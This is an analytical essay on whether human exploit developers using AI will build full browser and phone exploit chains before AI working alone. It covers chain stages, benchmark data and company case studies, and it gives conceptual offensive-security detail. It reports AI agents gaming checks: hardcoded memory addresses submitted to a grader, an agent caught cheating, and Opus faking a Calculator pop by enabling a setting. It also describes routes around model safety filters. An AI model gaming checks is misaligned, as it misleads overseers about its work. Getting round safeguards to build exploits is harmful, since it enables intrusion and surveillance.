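# Will professional exploit developers using AI reach full exploit chains before AI working alone?

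## What a full exploit chain is and who builds one

An exploit chain is a series of attacks on software, each using the access gained by the one before. A full chain starts with something a computer or phone receives from outside, such as a web page or text message, and breaks through every layer of protection until the attacker controls the device. Spyware companies and intelligence services use full chains to break into the devices of people they want to watch. Security researchers also build them, to win prize money and get the flaws fixed. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) gives an estimate from the security company XBOW that, before language models, a chain against Google's Chrome browser took four people six to nine months.

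AI models now do a good part of that work. The claim under examination is that AI would first produce full chains by raising the output of the teams who already build browser and phone exploits, rather than by replacing them.

### Through the layers of a browser

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to make a program do what the attacker wants. A proof of concept is a short program that shows only that the flaw is real. Chromium's *Security for Agents* is a guide for AI agents that look for bugs in the open-source code beneath Chrome and Microsoft Edge. It stresses the difference between a proof of concept and an exploit. A proof of concept is harmless by definition, and for many bugs the right kind of crash is enough proof.

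XBOW's chain of August 2026 started from a web page and ended by opening the Calculator program on the computer. Exploit demonstrations usually open Calculator because it is harmless, but an attacker who can start it could start a harmful program instead. The page first reaches the renderer, the confined browser process that handles web content. The renderer runs V8, the engine that turns the page's JavaScript into machine code. The first bug was in one of V8's compilers, and it gave XBOW a primitive, a limited capability from which an attacker builds the rest of an exploit. This one let XBOW read and write anywhere within one reserved region of memory.

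That region is itself a sandbox, a barrier that confines a program or part of it so that taking it over does not give access to the whole machine. V8's sandbox is a small one inside the renderer, with four gigabytes of address space that hold most of the page's JavaScript objects. The second bug, in the handling of animated images, gave XBOW a single chosen write outside that space, which was enough to continue.

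The operating system puts another sandbox around the whole renderer, so even an attacker who fully controls the process cannot freely reach the rest of the machine. XBOW got past this sandbox through a bug in Crashpad, Chrome's crash handler. Crashpad runs without a sandbox, so code running in it ran directly on the computer.

An attacker who controls the renderer has other ways out of it. Chrome's graphics and network processes have weaker sandboxes than the renderer, and its main browser process has none. The attacker can therefore target the browser process directly or, as the security firm Calif explains in *Journey to Root, Episode I*, go through the graphics process first. Another target is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the device.

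On phones, attackers often have to compromise the kernel. Each app runs in its own sandbox, so an attacker who escapes one may only land in another. GitHub Security Lab's *One day short of a full chain* (2021) describes a chain that ran from Chrome through several Android components to the kernel. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, needed only two bugs to reach the kernel of a Pixel 9 (Project Zero, 2026). The first was in a decoder for Dolby audio. The phone transcribes incoming audio messages before anyone opens them, so the attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to do anything. The second was in a driver, which is software the kernel uses to operate a piece of hardware.

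### The work, in order

Project Zero also published rough timings for that chain, which makes it a good guide to where the effort goes.

The team looked at other audio decoders, with mixed results, before choosing Dolby's as its target. It then spent about three weeks studying how data enters the decoder and setting up tools to debug it. A researcher spent roughly four weeks writing an analysis tool for the driver. Finding the bugs took less time, under two days for the first and under one day for the second. Both were zero-days, vulnerabilities that the vendor does not yet know about. Attackers also use n-days, which have already been disclosed or patched but still work on devices without the update.

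Turning the bugs into exploits took much longer, an estimated eight person-weeks for the decoder and three weeks for a basic version of the driver exploit. Those weeks went into building primitives and defeating mitigations, which are defences that make a bug harder to exploit without removing it. Project Zero was lucky with two mitigations. The Pixel 9 lacked a filter on the requests the decoder process can make to the kernel, and a working filter would have added at least a month. Its scheme for hiding the kernel's location in memory was also ineffective. A working one would have added about six weeks, and the researchers say they might then have given up. They have not managed to exploit the same audio bug on the iPhone, because Apple's build of the decoder has an extra check that stops the faulty write.

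Mitigations sometimes stop expert exploit developers. Esage (2026), an independent researcher, spent several weeks working full-time on Chrome. She got some of her bugs past the browser's defences, but others were blocked "despite my best effort".

The developers then have to join the stages so that each one leaves behind exactly what the next one needs. XBOW's team gave every stage a defined interface so that it could swap one out without rebuilding the others. After that, the chain must work more than once. Calif had a Chrome chain running on Windows at the beginning of May 2026, but it failed too often, so Calif tuned it on and off for a couple more weeks until it worked nearly every time. Trivial details can still cause failures at this point. Bieri (2026), in *Pwn2Own Tokyo 2026*, recalls losing a contest attempt on a car entertainment system in 2025 because the network address on stage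 was longer than the one his team had practised with, which made their payload one byte too long.

The last job, maintenance, never really ends, because software updates move things around in memory, close bugs and remove components. In a follow-up in May, Project Zero (2026) described moving the Pixel 9 chain to the Pixel 10. The audio stage mostly needed new memory offsets, plus some trial and error around one changed defence. The driver stage could not be reused because the new phone does not have that driver. The researchers audited its replacement for two hours, found an even easier bug, and had a full exploit in less than a day. If the replacement had been written more carefully, they would have had only the audio stage and no working chain.

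An exploit chain works only if every stage works. If the stages succeed independently with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, the chain succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, so each unreliable stage lowers the odds. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports an escape that succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time. A chain combining it with a renderer exploit that works 90 percent of the time would succeed 63 to 72 percent of the time. Each failed attempt may also cause a crash that the victim notices or the vendor records.

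### Who does it

The best public count of who uses such exploits comes from Google's threat analysts, whose report *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. Google attributed 42 of them, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). It tied 18, definitely or probably, to commercial surveillance vendors, the firms that make and sell spyware, and 15 to state espionage groups. Private firms are therefore at least level with governments in these counts. However, the counts are of single vulnerabilities, many of which were never part of a browser or phone chain, and they leave out any that went undetected.

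The group that uses a chain often did not build it. A post on Apple's developer forum quotes findings from Google's analysts, under the title *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, that several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups had used the same iPhone chain in separate campaigns since at least November 2025. Exploits can change hands through brokers, firms that buy them from developers and resell them, often to governments. The prices brokers offer are among the few public signs of how scarce the developers' skill is.

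Contest and bounty researchers do similar work in public. At the Pwn2Own contests, they attack current products on stage within a time limit, and the vendors get the details afterwards. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, reported over $1.2 million in prizes at the October 2026 event in Ireland, nearly half of it for one model of phone. Through bounty programmes, vendors pay for reports about their own products, including reports that cover only a single stage of a chain. The researcher who found the sandbox escape with the 70 to 80 percent success rate earned $250,000 without supplying a renderer exploit.

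Teams tend to divide the work by software component. At Project Zero, different members found the decoder bug and the driver bug. A firm can also keep finished stages in stock. Dolby played down the audio decoder bug, arguing that an attacker would need other vulnerabilities as well. Project Zero replied that there is strong evidence that exploit vendors already hold kernel exploits for most Android devices. For a vendor with such an exploit, AI that supplied only the decoder bug would have completed a full chain.

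### A chain made by hand

In May 2026, the Taiwanese researcher Orange Tsai of the firm DEVCORE won $175,000 at Pwn2Own Berlin for breaking out of Microsoft Edge. Tsai (2026), in *The Last Proof of Human Craft*, calls the exploit chain completely handmade, with "no AI at all". It used no memory corruption, only logic bugs, in which each feature does roughly what its programmers wrote but the features together allow something nobody intended. Tsai counts five bugs and two Windows features, while the contest's organisers at the Zero Day Initiative (2026) credited him with four bugs.

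*In Origin We Trust* (Tsai, 2026) describes the usual route as going through a memory bug in the engine, then V8's inner sandbox, then the browser's internal messaging system or the kernel. Tsai skipped these steps and started in the privileged browser process. A sign-in feature for business accounts let him run his own script on any website. From there he reached an internal Edge page with more powers than a web page has, used it to write a file of his choice to disk, and got Windows to start a program he had planted. The whole exploit is under 100 lines long, according to The Hacker News' *Researcher Reveals How Logic Bugs Alone Cracked Microsoft Edge* (2026), and Microsoft shipped a fix the day after his demonstration. Individually, two of the flaws looked minor, each rated 5.4 out of 10 in Microsoft's records.

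They did not look important to Tsai either. He had picked a part of the browser that few people study. Of more than 3,000 vulnerabilities fixed in Chrome over five years, fewer than 20 concerned it. He found the first bug there, judged it minor, and left it in his notes for weeks. Then, while rereading about the browser's design, he wondered which tab "current tab" referred to in the code. He delayed the attack by a few seconds, switched tabs, and saw his script run on Google's site. The parts of the job he did by hand were choosing a little-studied area and later seeing how a minor bug could be used. These also seem the hardest to write down as instructions.

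A single chain is weak evidence, and Tsai, whose team also won the Berlin contest overall, is far from a typical exploit developer. His success shows that a person could still build a chain by hand in May 2026, but not that a model would have missed the same bugs. He also doesn't always work without AI. The chain came out of a wider study that found about 20 logic bugs, and in his summary of that study he promises to cover how AI helped.

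### Two routes, and what counts

On the assisted route, experienced exploit developers direct AI, judge its results and join the pieces. On the autonomous route, AI produces the chain after an initial instruction, with little or no further human technical help. These are the ends of a scale, and most real projects fall between them. One way to place a project is by its interventions, which are any human inputs after the first instruction, from "keep going" to a technical idea. The count alone can mislead, since one good hint may help more than fifty messages telling the model to continue, and an expert may have picked the target and prepared the tools before the first instruction. Uplift is the gain in speed, success or quality that AI gives a person or team over the same work without it. The assisted route is already taught commercially. In August 2026, Esage taught Zero Day Engineering's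 *Chrome Full Chain Exploit Engineering*, a four-day course that cost up to €8,000 a seat and includes AI throughout.

The claim also depends on what counts as a full chain, because people use the phrase loosely. Google's *Announcing the Chrome Browser Full Chain Exploit Bonus* (2023) attached money to the term, and Vumetric's *Google triples rewards for Chrome sandbox escape chain exploits* (2023) quotes the conditions: the attack had to be fully remote, show attacker control outside the sandbox, and work on a release of Chrome that users could have. With small changes to cover phones, those conditions make a usable test. An attack is a full chain if

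1. it starts from content that a remote attacker can deliver, with no earlier foothold on the device;
2. it ends with code of the attacker's choice running outside every sandbox, which on a phone normally means in the kernel or in something about as powerful;
3. it runs from beginning to end as one attack, on a version that the vendor shipped to users, with the standard defences switched on.

The test does not require zero-days, so a chain of n-days counts if it is labeled as such. It sets no minimum success rate, though the rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the chain. It also does not require persistence, which means keeping control after a restart. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* lists Google's top reward for a zero-click Pixel chain with persistence and half as much for the same chain without it.

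The XBOW, Tsai and Pixel 9 chains all pass this test. A sandbox escape alone does not, however much it earns, because it assumes the attacker already controls the renderer. Chromium's developers even let bug hunters simulate a compromised renderer with a modified copy of the browser. Calif's chain falls one barrier short of passing, although Calif calls it a full chain. It defeats V8's sandbox and takes over the graphics process, but on Windows that process has a sandbox of its own.

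## Why expert help should bring the first chain sooner, and when it stops mattering

A model that handles most stages well can still be bad at whole chains, because the stages' probabilities of success multiply. If AI working alone gets through each of n stages with probability p, it completes the chain with probability pⁿ. If an expert rescues a share r of the failures, perhaps by noticing a wrong assumption or suggesting another way to build a primitive, each stage succeeds with probability p + r(1−p) and the whole chain with probability (p + r(1−p))ⁿ.

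With five stages and an expert who rescues half of the failures, the formula gives:

| p (one stage, AI alone) | Chain, AI alone | Chain, AI with expert | Difference in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.2% | 12% | 11 |
| 0.50 | 3% | 24% | 21 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 44% | 28 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 77% | 18 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 88% | 11 |

The expert adds most to the chance of a full chain when the model is moderately capable. With a weaker model, the expert multiplies the odds by more, nearly fifty times at p = 0.3, but the chain still usually fails. A very strong model seldom fails, so the expert has little left to fix.

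A person can rescue a stuck model without giving it a technical idea. The researcher in Hacktron's *i let claude opus to write me a chrome exploit* spent a week messaging several sessions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The researcher split the job into subtasks and saved progress between sessions, but never explained an exploitation technique.

### Which stages need rescuing

The formula treats all stages as equally hard, but they aren't. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave AI models 41 known V8 bugs, along with the patches that fixed them, and recorded how far each model got. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached the faulty code for all 41, triggered 37 of the bugs, built a primitive inside V8's sandbox with 35, got outside that sandbox with 21 and ran its own code with 18. Its success rates from one step to the next were about 90, 95, 60 and 86 percent. It failed on 14 bugs at the sandbox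 escape, more than at the other steps combined.

A hypothetical expert who rescued half of the failures at that step would raise the final count from 18 to 24. Rescuing half of the failures at every step would raise it to 28. Most of the gain comes from that one step, so a specialist in V8's sandbox should help more here than a good all-rounder. These are best-of-three results, and they stop inside the renderer, well short of a full chain.

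The rescue share r is harder to estimate and can be negative. Lee and Brumley also tried automatic coaching, with messages that told the model to test its work, wrap up or keep going. With coaching, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 built engine primitives for 22 bugs, up from 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs failed from technical errors, and Mythos Preview's final count fell from 18 to 16. These generic messages are weak evidence of what an expert could do, but experts also make mistakes. In one case, Mythos Preview succeeded by a path that Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the bug had privately rejected as too complex to work reliably. If either had been directing the model, they might have steered it away from that path.

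If the problems that models still fail on as they improve are mostly ones that people also find hard, r will fall over time and the expert's advantage will shrink faster than in the table.

### Trying again instead

If another attempt costs little and a program can tell whether it worked, retrying is a cheaper way to deal with failure than adding an expert. Exploits are easy to check automatically. If one is supposed to open Calculator, a script can run it on a test machine and check whether Calculator opens. With a 17 percent chance of success each time, ten independent attempts by the AI alone would succeed at least once about 84 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a single attempt by the expert and AI together. Four attempts are enough to overtake the pair's single attempt. The pair can retry too, and ten of their attempts would almost never all fail, but a person can work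 on only so many at once, while a company can run a thousand copies of a model overnight if it can pay for them.

Checking each stage separately helps AI even more. A second independent try at a stage succeeds in a share p of the cases where the first failed, so in this model an expert helps more than a single retry only when r is greater than p. At p = 0.7, a retry helps more than an expert who rescues half of the failures, and a chain of five stages with two tries at each succeeds 62 percent of the time.

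In January 2026 Sean Heelan, in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, reported an experiment that measured what this kind of search costs. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 had found him a zero-day in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. He gave the vulnerability to agents built on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in six scenarios with different mitigations and goals. Each agent got ten runs of up to 30 million tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and AI companies charge for them. A full run with Opus cost about $30.

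The agents wrote over 40 working exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, most in under an hour. In the hardest scenario, the exploit had to write a file to disk even though Heelan had removed QuickJS's file functions and turned on a series of defences. GPT-5.2 did this in just over three hours, using 50 million tokens. That run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the others Heelan ran in parallel. *AI and Security*, from heise online, estimates that a medium-sized criminal gang could afford a thousand times as much.

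Heelan concludes that the number of tokens a group can use will soon limit its ability to develop exploits, and that the number of hackers it employs will matter much less. For this to hold, he says, the model must be able to search for a solution and have a fast, accurate way to check it, both without human help. It also helps if the search can happen offline. Developers can build a browser chain entirely on their own machines, but an intruder moving through someone else's network can't search as freely, because one wrong step may expose the whole operation.

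QuickJS is an easy target, though. Heelan estimates that the engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times more complex, and the agents got past the defences through gaps that human exploit developers already use. Calif similarly says that Ladybird, a young browser, took a few hours to exploit, while a specialist team needs months to compromise Chrome's renderer and is then still confined to the sandbox.

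Larger token budgets have since worked for Chrome exploits, but success also depended on the model. Hacktron's *Security research & insights* lists a comparison of three model configurations that consumed 2.096 billion tokens, about forty times as many as Heelan's hardest run. Only GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra completed the exploit chain.

### When another try adds little

The 84 percent figure is right only if every attempt has the same 17 percent chance of success, regardless of how the others went. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the true figure is lower whenever a model's success rate varies from problem to problem. Suppose the model can never complete half of the possible chains and succeeds 34 percent of the time on the rest. Its average success rate is still 17 percent, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls to 49 percent, and more attempts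 could never raise it above 50 percent.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)? (2025)* describes the same pattern in maths problems and in attempts to get models to break their safety rules. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails drops exponentially with more attempts, but the average over many problems improves far more slowly. Someone building a chain doesn't know in advance whether a given bug is hopeless.

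Exploit tests show that extra attempts sometimes help and sometimes don't. Anthropic gave its older Opus 4.6 about 350 chances to produce a Firefox exploit, and it eventually did, so repetition can work even with a weak model. But when Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *ExploitGym*, gave the same model up to six hours on each of 898 known vulnerabilities, it had solved about 15 after half an hour and gained almost nothing after that. Mythos Preview was still solving more after two hours, with no clear plateau. But in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran several thousand scans over the Linux kernel and found bugs that an attacker could trigger remotely, and Mythos Preview could not turn any of them into an exploit.

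This limits how far retries can replace an expert. A retry helps when the last attempt was unlucky. If the model lacks an idea, or has settled on a bug that nobody could exploit, an expert can supply the idea or tell it to move on. Models sometimes switch bugs without help. Wang and colleagues found that in 69 of the 226 tasks where Mythos Preview broke in, it had used a different bug from the one they had supplied. Switching models also makes attempts less alike. Mythos Preview solved 56 tasks that no other model solved, and GPT-5.5 solved 26 such tasks.

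Retries also need a check that the model can't fool. In Lee and Brumley's test, models submitted 429 programs with hardcoded memory addresses, which would have worked only if the memory layout stayed the same. The grader changed the layout between rounds, so none of them earned credit. According to heise online, Heelan also caught one of his agents trying to cheat. Building such a check takes knowledge of exploits, so the expert may do part of the work before giving the model its first instruction.

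Logic bugs are harder still to check because they don't produce a sign as obvious as a crash, and Carlini and colleagues say their validation is no longer near-perfect for these bugs. For a chain like Tsai's, a script could confirm that the last step worked, but there would be much less evidence for checking the earlier steps.

### What teams have besides skill

Already having finished stages may help a team more than having an expert rescue the AI. A team that has three of the five stages needs AI for only two. At p = 0.7, AI alone completes two stages 49 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for all five with an expert's help. This advantage also eventually shrinks as p rises, but it doesn't require anyone to sit with the model.

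Teams also know techniques that they have never published, which a model can't learn from its training data. But models can apparently work some of them out. Heelan couldn't find GPT-5.2's solution to his hardest scenario written down anywhere, though he wouldn't be surprised if professionals knew it. Each technique a model works out gives the teams that already knew it less of an advantage.

Test devices matter most for phones. ExploitGym's tasks run in software containers that a computer can reset at any time, and none of them involve iOS or Android. To make thousands of automatic attempts on a phone, a team needs a supply of phones, or good copies of them, that it can crash and restart. Customers provide money for tokens and can say which devices and software versions a chain has to work on.

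Access to the models also matters, because AI companies block most exploit work for ordinary users. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and in 88 percent of cases the filters stopped it before it ran any tools. For a user behind those filters, p is close to zero however capable the model is.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme lifts some of these restrictions for security professionals it has vetted. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with looser safeguards. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for vulnerability research and exploit validation. On a set of requests that included developing exploit chains, Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance rate only from 1.5 to 2.0 percent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which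 is available only through Red, complied 95 percent of the time.

In November OpenAI released a stronger model for finding and validating exploitable vulnerabilities, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that it went first to a select group of Red customers. Approved customers can also get help with computing budget, the limit Heelan expects to matter most, since OpenAI's *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits.

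Vetted access helps some professionals much more than others. Applicants must pass identity checks, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about what they will do, which is easier for a bounty researcher than for a spyware vendor. Access can also help AI working alone reach a full chain sooner, because an approved firm can leave the model to run by itself. AI companies have their strongest models before anyone else, and without the filters, so they are the most likely to build a chain with no expert help.

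People outside these programmes can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hacktron's *posthog rce* reports trying several of them on a V8 exploit because government restrictions and company guardrails had made the leading models too unreliable.

### Do novices gain more?

AI arguably helps beginners more than experts. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a remotely exploitable vulnerability overnight, and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Without the model, they would presumably have had nothing. An expert might have built the exploit without it, but more slowly, so the beginner gains far more proportionally.

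But a novice who can't rescue any failures has r = 0, so the pair succeeds exactly as often as AI alone. The engineers' overnight exploits are evidence for the autonomous route, because the engineers contributed only the request. They were also programmers at the company that built the model, with unrestricted access to it. Carlini and colleagues don't describe the overnight exploits as full chains. A research team with long experience of memory corruption worked with the model to join a browser exploit to a sandbox escape and a kernel exploit.

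The claim about novices has more support on easier tasks. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), the test subject, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, used an AI framework to solve four of the five contest challenges listed.

Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 people through a 24-hour university hacking contest with an AI assistant. Skill with AI partly made up for a lack of security knowledge. Of the participants who were strong in AI skill but weak in security knowledge, 64 percent reached middling or high scores. Of those who had neither, 85 percent solved at most one challenge. Some of the weaker players pasted in the same challenge repeatedly, hoping for a better answer, which worked only 13 percent of the time. They did this in a single conversation, so each attempt carried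 over mistakes from the last. The best players told the model what they thought was going on and gave it the details it was missing.

Agents that Tang and colleagues ran on the same challenges without human help produced the result least favourable to the assisted route. The best agent would have finished second among the human teams, at a cost of under $100, using models the humans also had. For most of those teams, human involvement seems to have hurt. However, only three of the 41 participants counted as experts, and none of the challenges was anything like a browser chain. Reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code, was the only category where people solved a larger share than the agents. It is also a large part of attacking phones and other closed systems, so experts may remain useful there for longer.

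### How long the lead lasts

The model gives a rough way to measure the experts' head start. With five stages and r = 0.5, an expert working with AI reaches even odds of completing a chain in one attempt when p is about 0.74, while AI alone needs p to reach about 0.87. The experts' lead lasts as long as AI takes to improve from 0.74 to 0.87.

That may not be long. In May 2026 the best model in Wang and colleagues' tests exploited 17 percent of the ExploitGym vulnerabilities within two hours, with the standard defences off. Bot Mutiny reports that on OpenAI's own version of the test, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1 percent in August and GPT-6 Cyber 48.5 percent in November. It also reports that on Linux, GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research tools. If p rose as fast as the ExploitGym score did between August and November,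 it would go from 0.74 to 0.87 in a little over two months. Those scores are only a loose stand-in for p, since a team picks the most promising bug for each stage and then faces the defences that the test leaves out.

Experts working with AI can lose their lead entirely if AI alone can easily retry. With ten independent attempts at the whole chain, AI alone reaches even odds at a p of about 0.58, earlier than an expert-AI pair that tries once. Longer attempts can also help a weaker model catch up. When OpenAI doubled ExploitBench's turn limit from 300 to 600, the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed.

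The need for an expert can end abruptly, as it did with a bug in FreeBSD, an operating system used mainly on servers. An independent research company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the bug, but only with human guidance. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found and exploited the same bug with no help after the initial request. This was an easy case because the defences that normally block such exploits didn't cover that code.

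## Chrome exploits that researchers built with AI

In 2026, three security companies, Hacktron, Calif and XBOW, published accounts of Chrome exploits that their researchers had built with AI. Some exploits got further through the browser than others, and the amount of human work varied widely. None of the companies had a second team do the same job without AI, so every claim about time saved depends on an estimate of how long the job used to take.

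### A week of unsticking Claude

Pedhapati, Hacktron's chief technical officer, directed its two experiments, one in April and one in July. His *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes the July experiment and looks back on the April one. He knew the April target, the chat app Discord, because he had broken into it before.

Discord is an Electron app, so it includes its own copy of Chrome's code. The copy gets security fixes only when Discord's developers update it. In April it was at version 138, nine major versions behind. Google publishes its fixes to V8, so anyone can read them and work out which vulnerabilities remain in apps that haven't updated. Discord's main window also had no operating-system sandbox, so an attacker needed two bugs instead of the usual three.

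Pedhapati first had Claude Opus 4.6 go through the vulnerabilities fixed since Chrome 138 and pick an easy one. According to Hacktron, this used most of the tokens. Over 22 sessions, Opus tried 27 approaches that failed. It could not exploit one bug that Pedhapati knew how to exploit himself, and neither of them could work out another that real attackers had used. Eventually Pedhapati chose a bug himself, one that Opus had already looked at without identifying it as easier than the others.

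Nobody had published an exploit for that bug. Working from the patch, Opus took a day to build a primitive for reading and writing memory inside V8's sandbox. Pedhapati tried the exploit on his everyday copy of Chrome and it worked there too, because he had not updated it. To escape V8's sandbox, he picked a bypass that another researcher had already reported to Chromium. After four more days, the exploit opened Calculator.

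The run used 2.33 billion tokens, which cost $2,283, and about 20 hours of Pedhapati's time, which he valued at $4,000. Even with this much automation, his time made up nearly two thirds of the total cost.

Pedhapati never used the debugger himself, and much of his work was noticing when sessions were repeating themselves without making progress and ending them. Opus kept guessing at memory layouts, and he had to make it measure them instead. At one point it opened Calculator by switching on a setting that lets a page start programs directly, which didn't show that the exploit worked. When Opus got stuck on something Pedhapati didn't understand either, he had to learn it before he could help, and he counts this among the slowest parts of the week.

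Hacktron calls his role "purely operational". This seems to understate it, since he chose both bugs that ended up in the exploit. Someone who didn't know V8 could have stopped the sessions that were looping, but would have had trouble telling which of dozens of patched bugs was worth another day of work.

The result is also not a full chain, because an attacker would need another flaw, in Discord's website, to get the malicious code into the app. Pedhapati did not look for one. He also checked several other Electron apps, including Slack, Notion and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. They all had the sandbox on, so each would have needed a third exploit. He was about 60 percent confident that he could break into Claude Desktop for a few thousand dollars. He still had money for tokens, but he ended the April run because he had run out of patience with supervising Opus.

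### The same researcher in July

Three months later, Pedhapati ran the three-way comparison mentioned earlier. He gave a similar task to GPT-5.6 Sol, at its Medium and Ultra settings, and to Grok 4.5. He provided the V8 source code from Chrome 149, a recent version, and told them to study its security fixes, then build primitives inside V8's sandbox, escape the sandbox, and run a command.

Sol Ultra was the only configuration to finish. It used three patched bugs, took three days and cost $1,596.89, with what Pedhapati calls "limited nudges". The other two got as far as leaking memory addresses, then kept returning to ideas that had already failed, so he stopped them.

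Ultra worked quite differently from Opus. A main agent started 74 sub-agents and gave them large jobs, such as building a whole primitive for reading memory. It then checked their results, threw out the wrong ones and combined the parts that worked. Sub-agents produced roughly 70 percent of the output. Whenever the main agent's working text grew too long, the software replaced it with a summary less than a tenth as long. This happened 33 times, and each time the agent could recover the details from its saved notes, scripts and debugger logs. In April, Opus had lost track of what it had tried once a conversation got long.

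Pedhapati calls the July result a full chain too, but it stops at the renderer. Like the April exploit, it escapes V8's sandbox and runs code in the process that handles the page. That was enough for a full chain in Discord's main window, which had no operating-system sandbox around that process, but a normal copy of Chrome has one. The July exploit also opened Calculator, which a sandboxed renderer can't normally do, so the operating-system sandbox was presumably off for the demonstration.

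The comparison suggests that most of the work of getting the model unstuck became unnecessary within three months. If the nudges took almost no time, the total cost fell from $6,283 to around $1,600. But Pedhapati doesn't say how many nudges he gave or what they contained, and even one could have helped a great deal. He had also learned from the first run and laid out the stages in advance for the second.

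Unfortunately, he stopped Sol Medium when it got stuck. In April he had spent 20 hours rescuing a model that was stuck in much the same way. Doing that again would have shown whether an expert using a weaker setting could match the stronger setting working nearly alone.

He now thinks exploit development "as we know it" is dead for anyone who can pay for enough computing. An exploit has many measurable intermediate states, he argues, so a model can find one, test it and move on to the next. He still expects professionals to matter by steering the search and judging the results, but he admits that the main agent was already doing this for its sub-agents.

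### Calif's three months

Calif had a harder task than Hacktron because its team had to find the bugs. Three people worked part-time with Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. They found the first bug in March, began assembling the exploit in April and had it working reliably in the first week of June. Google's bounty programme paid them $117,000 in total.

The exploit used five bugs. The first gave the team control of memory inside V8's sandbox. The team escaped the sandbox through a second bug, in V8's mechanism for pausing and resuming compiled code, with help from a third that leaked memory addresses. They then used two more bugs, one a leak and one that gave control of memory, to get from the renderer into the graphics process.

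Calif estimates that a top offensive security firm would once have needed six months to a year of full-time work. By that estimate, Calif's team was two to four times faster in calendar time. The gain in hours of work must be larger, but Calif doesn't say how many hours its people worked or how many people it assumed the firm would use.

Calif also recorded when the people's contribution was decisive and when the AI's was. It credits the people with finding the bugs, because choosing what information to give the models mattered most. The method was simple and involved no autonomous agents. The team asked for a shortlist of bugs that looked exploitable, then discussed the candidates with the model, confirming or rejecting each one.

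People also did better than Claude at one step of moving the exploit from V8's test program to Chrome, a job the team had left Claude to do alone. The test program has a built-in command that triggers one of the bugs, but Chrome doesn't let web pages use it. Claude tried many workarounds without finding the right one. Then someone sent it four words naming an internal object to forge, and it solved the problem immediately.

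In the earlier formula, this counts as a rescue that took almost no effort. Its importance is hard to judge. Without the hint, the team might have lost days, or a fresh session might have found the answer by chance. Calif didn't try a fresh session without the hint, and the model now has successors. But the hint did supply a technical idea, and Pedhapati says he never had to give Opus one.

According to the scorecard, the AI handled the arrangement of memory. Many browser exploits depend on the program putting the attacker's data exactly where a deleted object used to be, and small changes can ruin the arrangement. Claude and Codex did this with very little guidance. The team specified how reliable the exploit had to be, waited, and then tested whether it met that standard. Calif says its people could have done this work but preferred to spend their time on other things.

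Claude also supplied an idea that the people lacked. At one stage the exploit could read the graphics process's memory, but the contents came back as coordinates drawn in pixels, and nobody on the team knew how to turn these back into exact bytes. Claude pointed them to Sterbenz's lemma, a result about floating-point numbers. Computers store these with a limited number of digits, so subtracting one from another can introduce a rounding error. The lemma guarantees that there is no error when two positive numbers x and y are within a factor of two of each other:

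y/2 ≤ x ≤ 2y

The team's method narrowed in on each value by repeated subtraction. Since the lemma made those subtractions exact, the bytes came out intact.

Calif describes the person as the captain and the AI as the steering wheel, but that description doesn't fit the model's help with the lemma very well. A numerical analyst would have known the lemma, but exploit teams don't usually include one. In this case, the model helped the experts most outside their own field.

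Quang Luong, who found the bugs, had "virtually no background in browser research" before the project. This fits poorly with the idea that AI will mainly speed up people who already build browser exploits. But Luong was not an ordinary beginner, since he worked at a security firm with two colleagues, and Calif itself says that insight into exploit development comes only from experience. The case is good evidence that a security researcher can move into browsers quickly with AI, but not that someone could do so without experienced colleagues nearby.

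#### Is the graphics process far enough?

Calif calls its exploit a full chain because it believes that where a chain ends depends on the attacker's purpose and can be anywhere between the renderer and the kernel. The exploit fails the test set out earlier because the graphics process is itself sandboxed on Windows.

Researchers could reasonably use a somewhat looser definition, since a renderer exploit combined with an escape into another process is already a chain of several exploits. A spyware customer who wants the files on a computer would still need at least one more bug, and Calif's account doesn't show how long it would have taken to add one.

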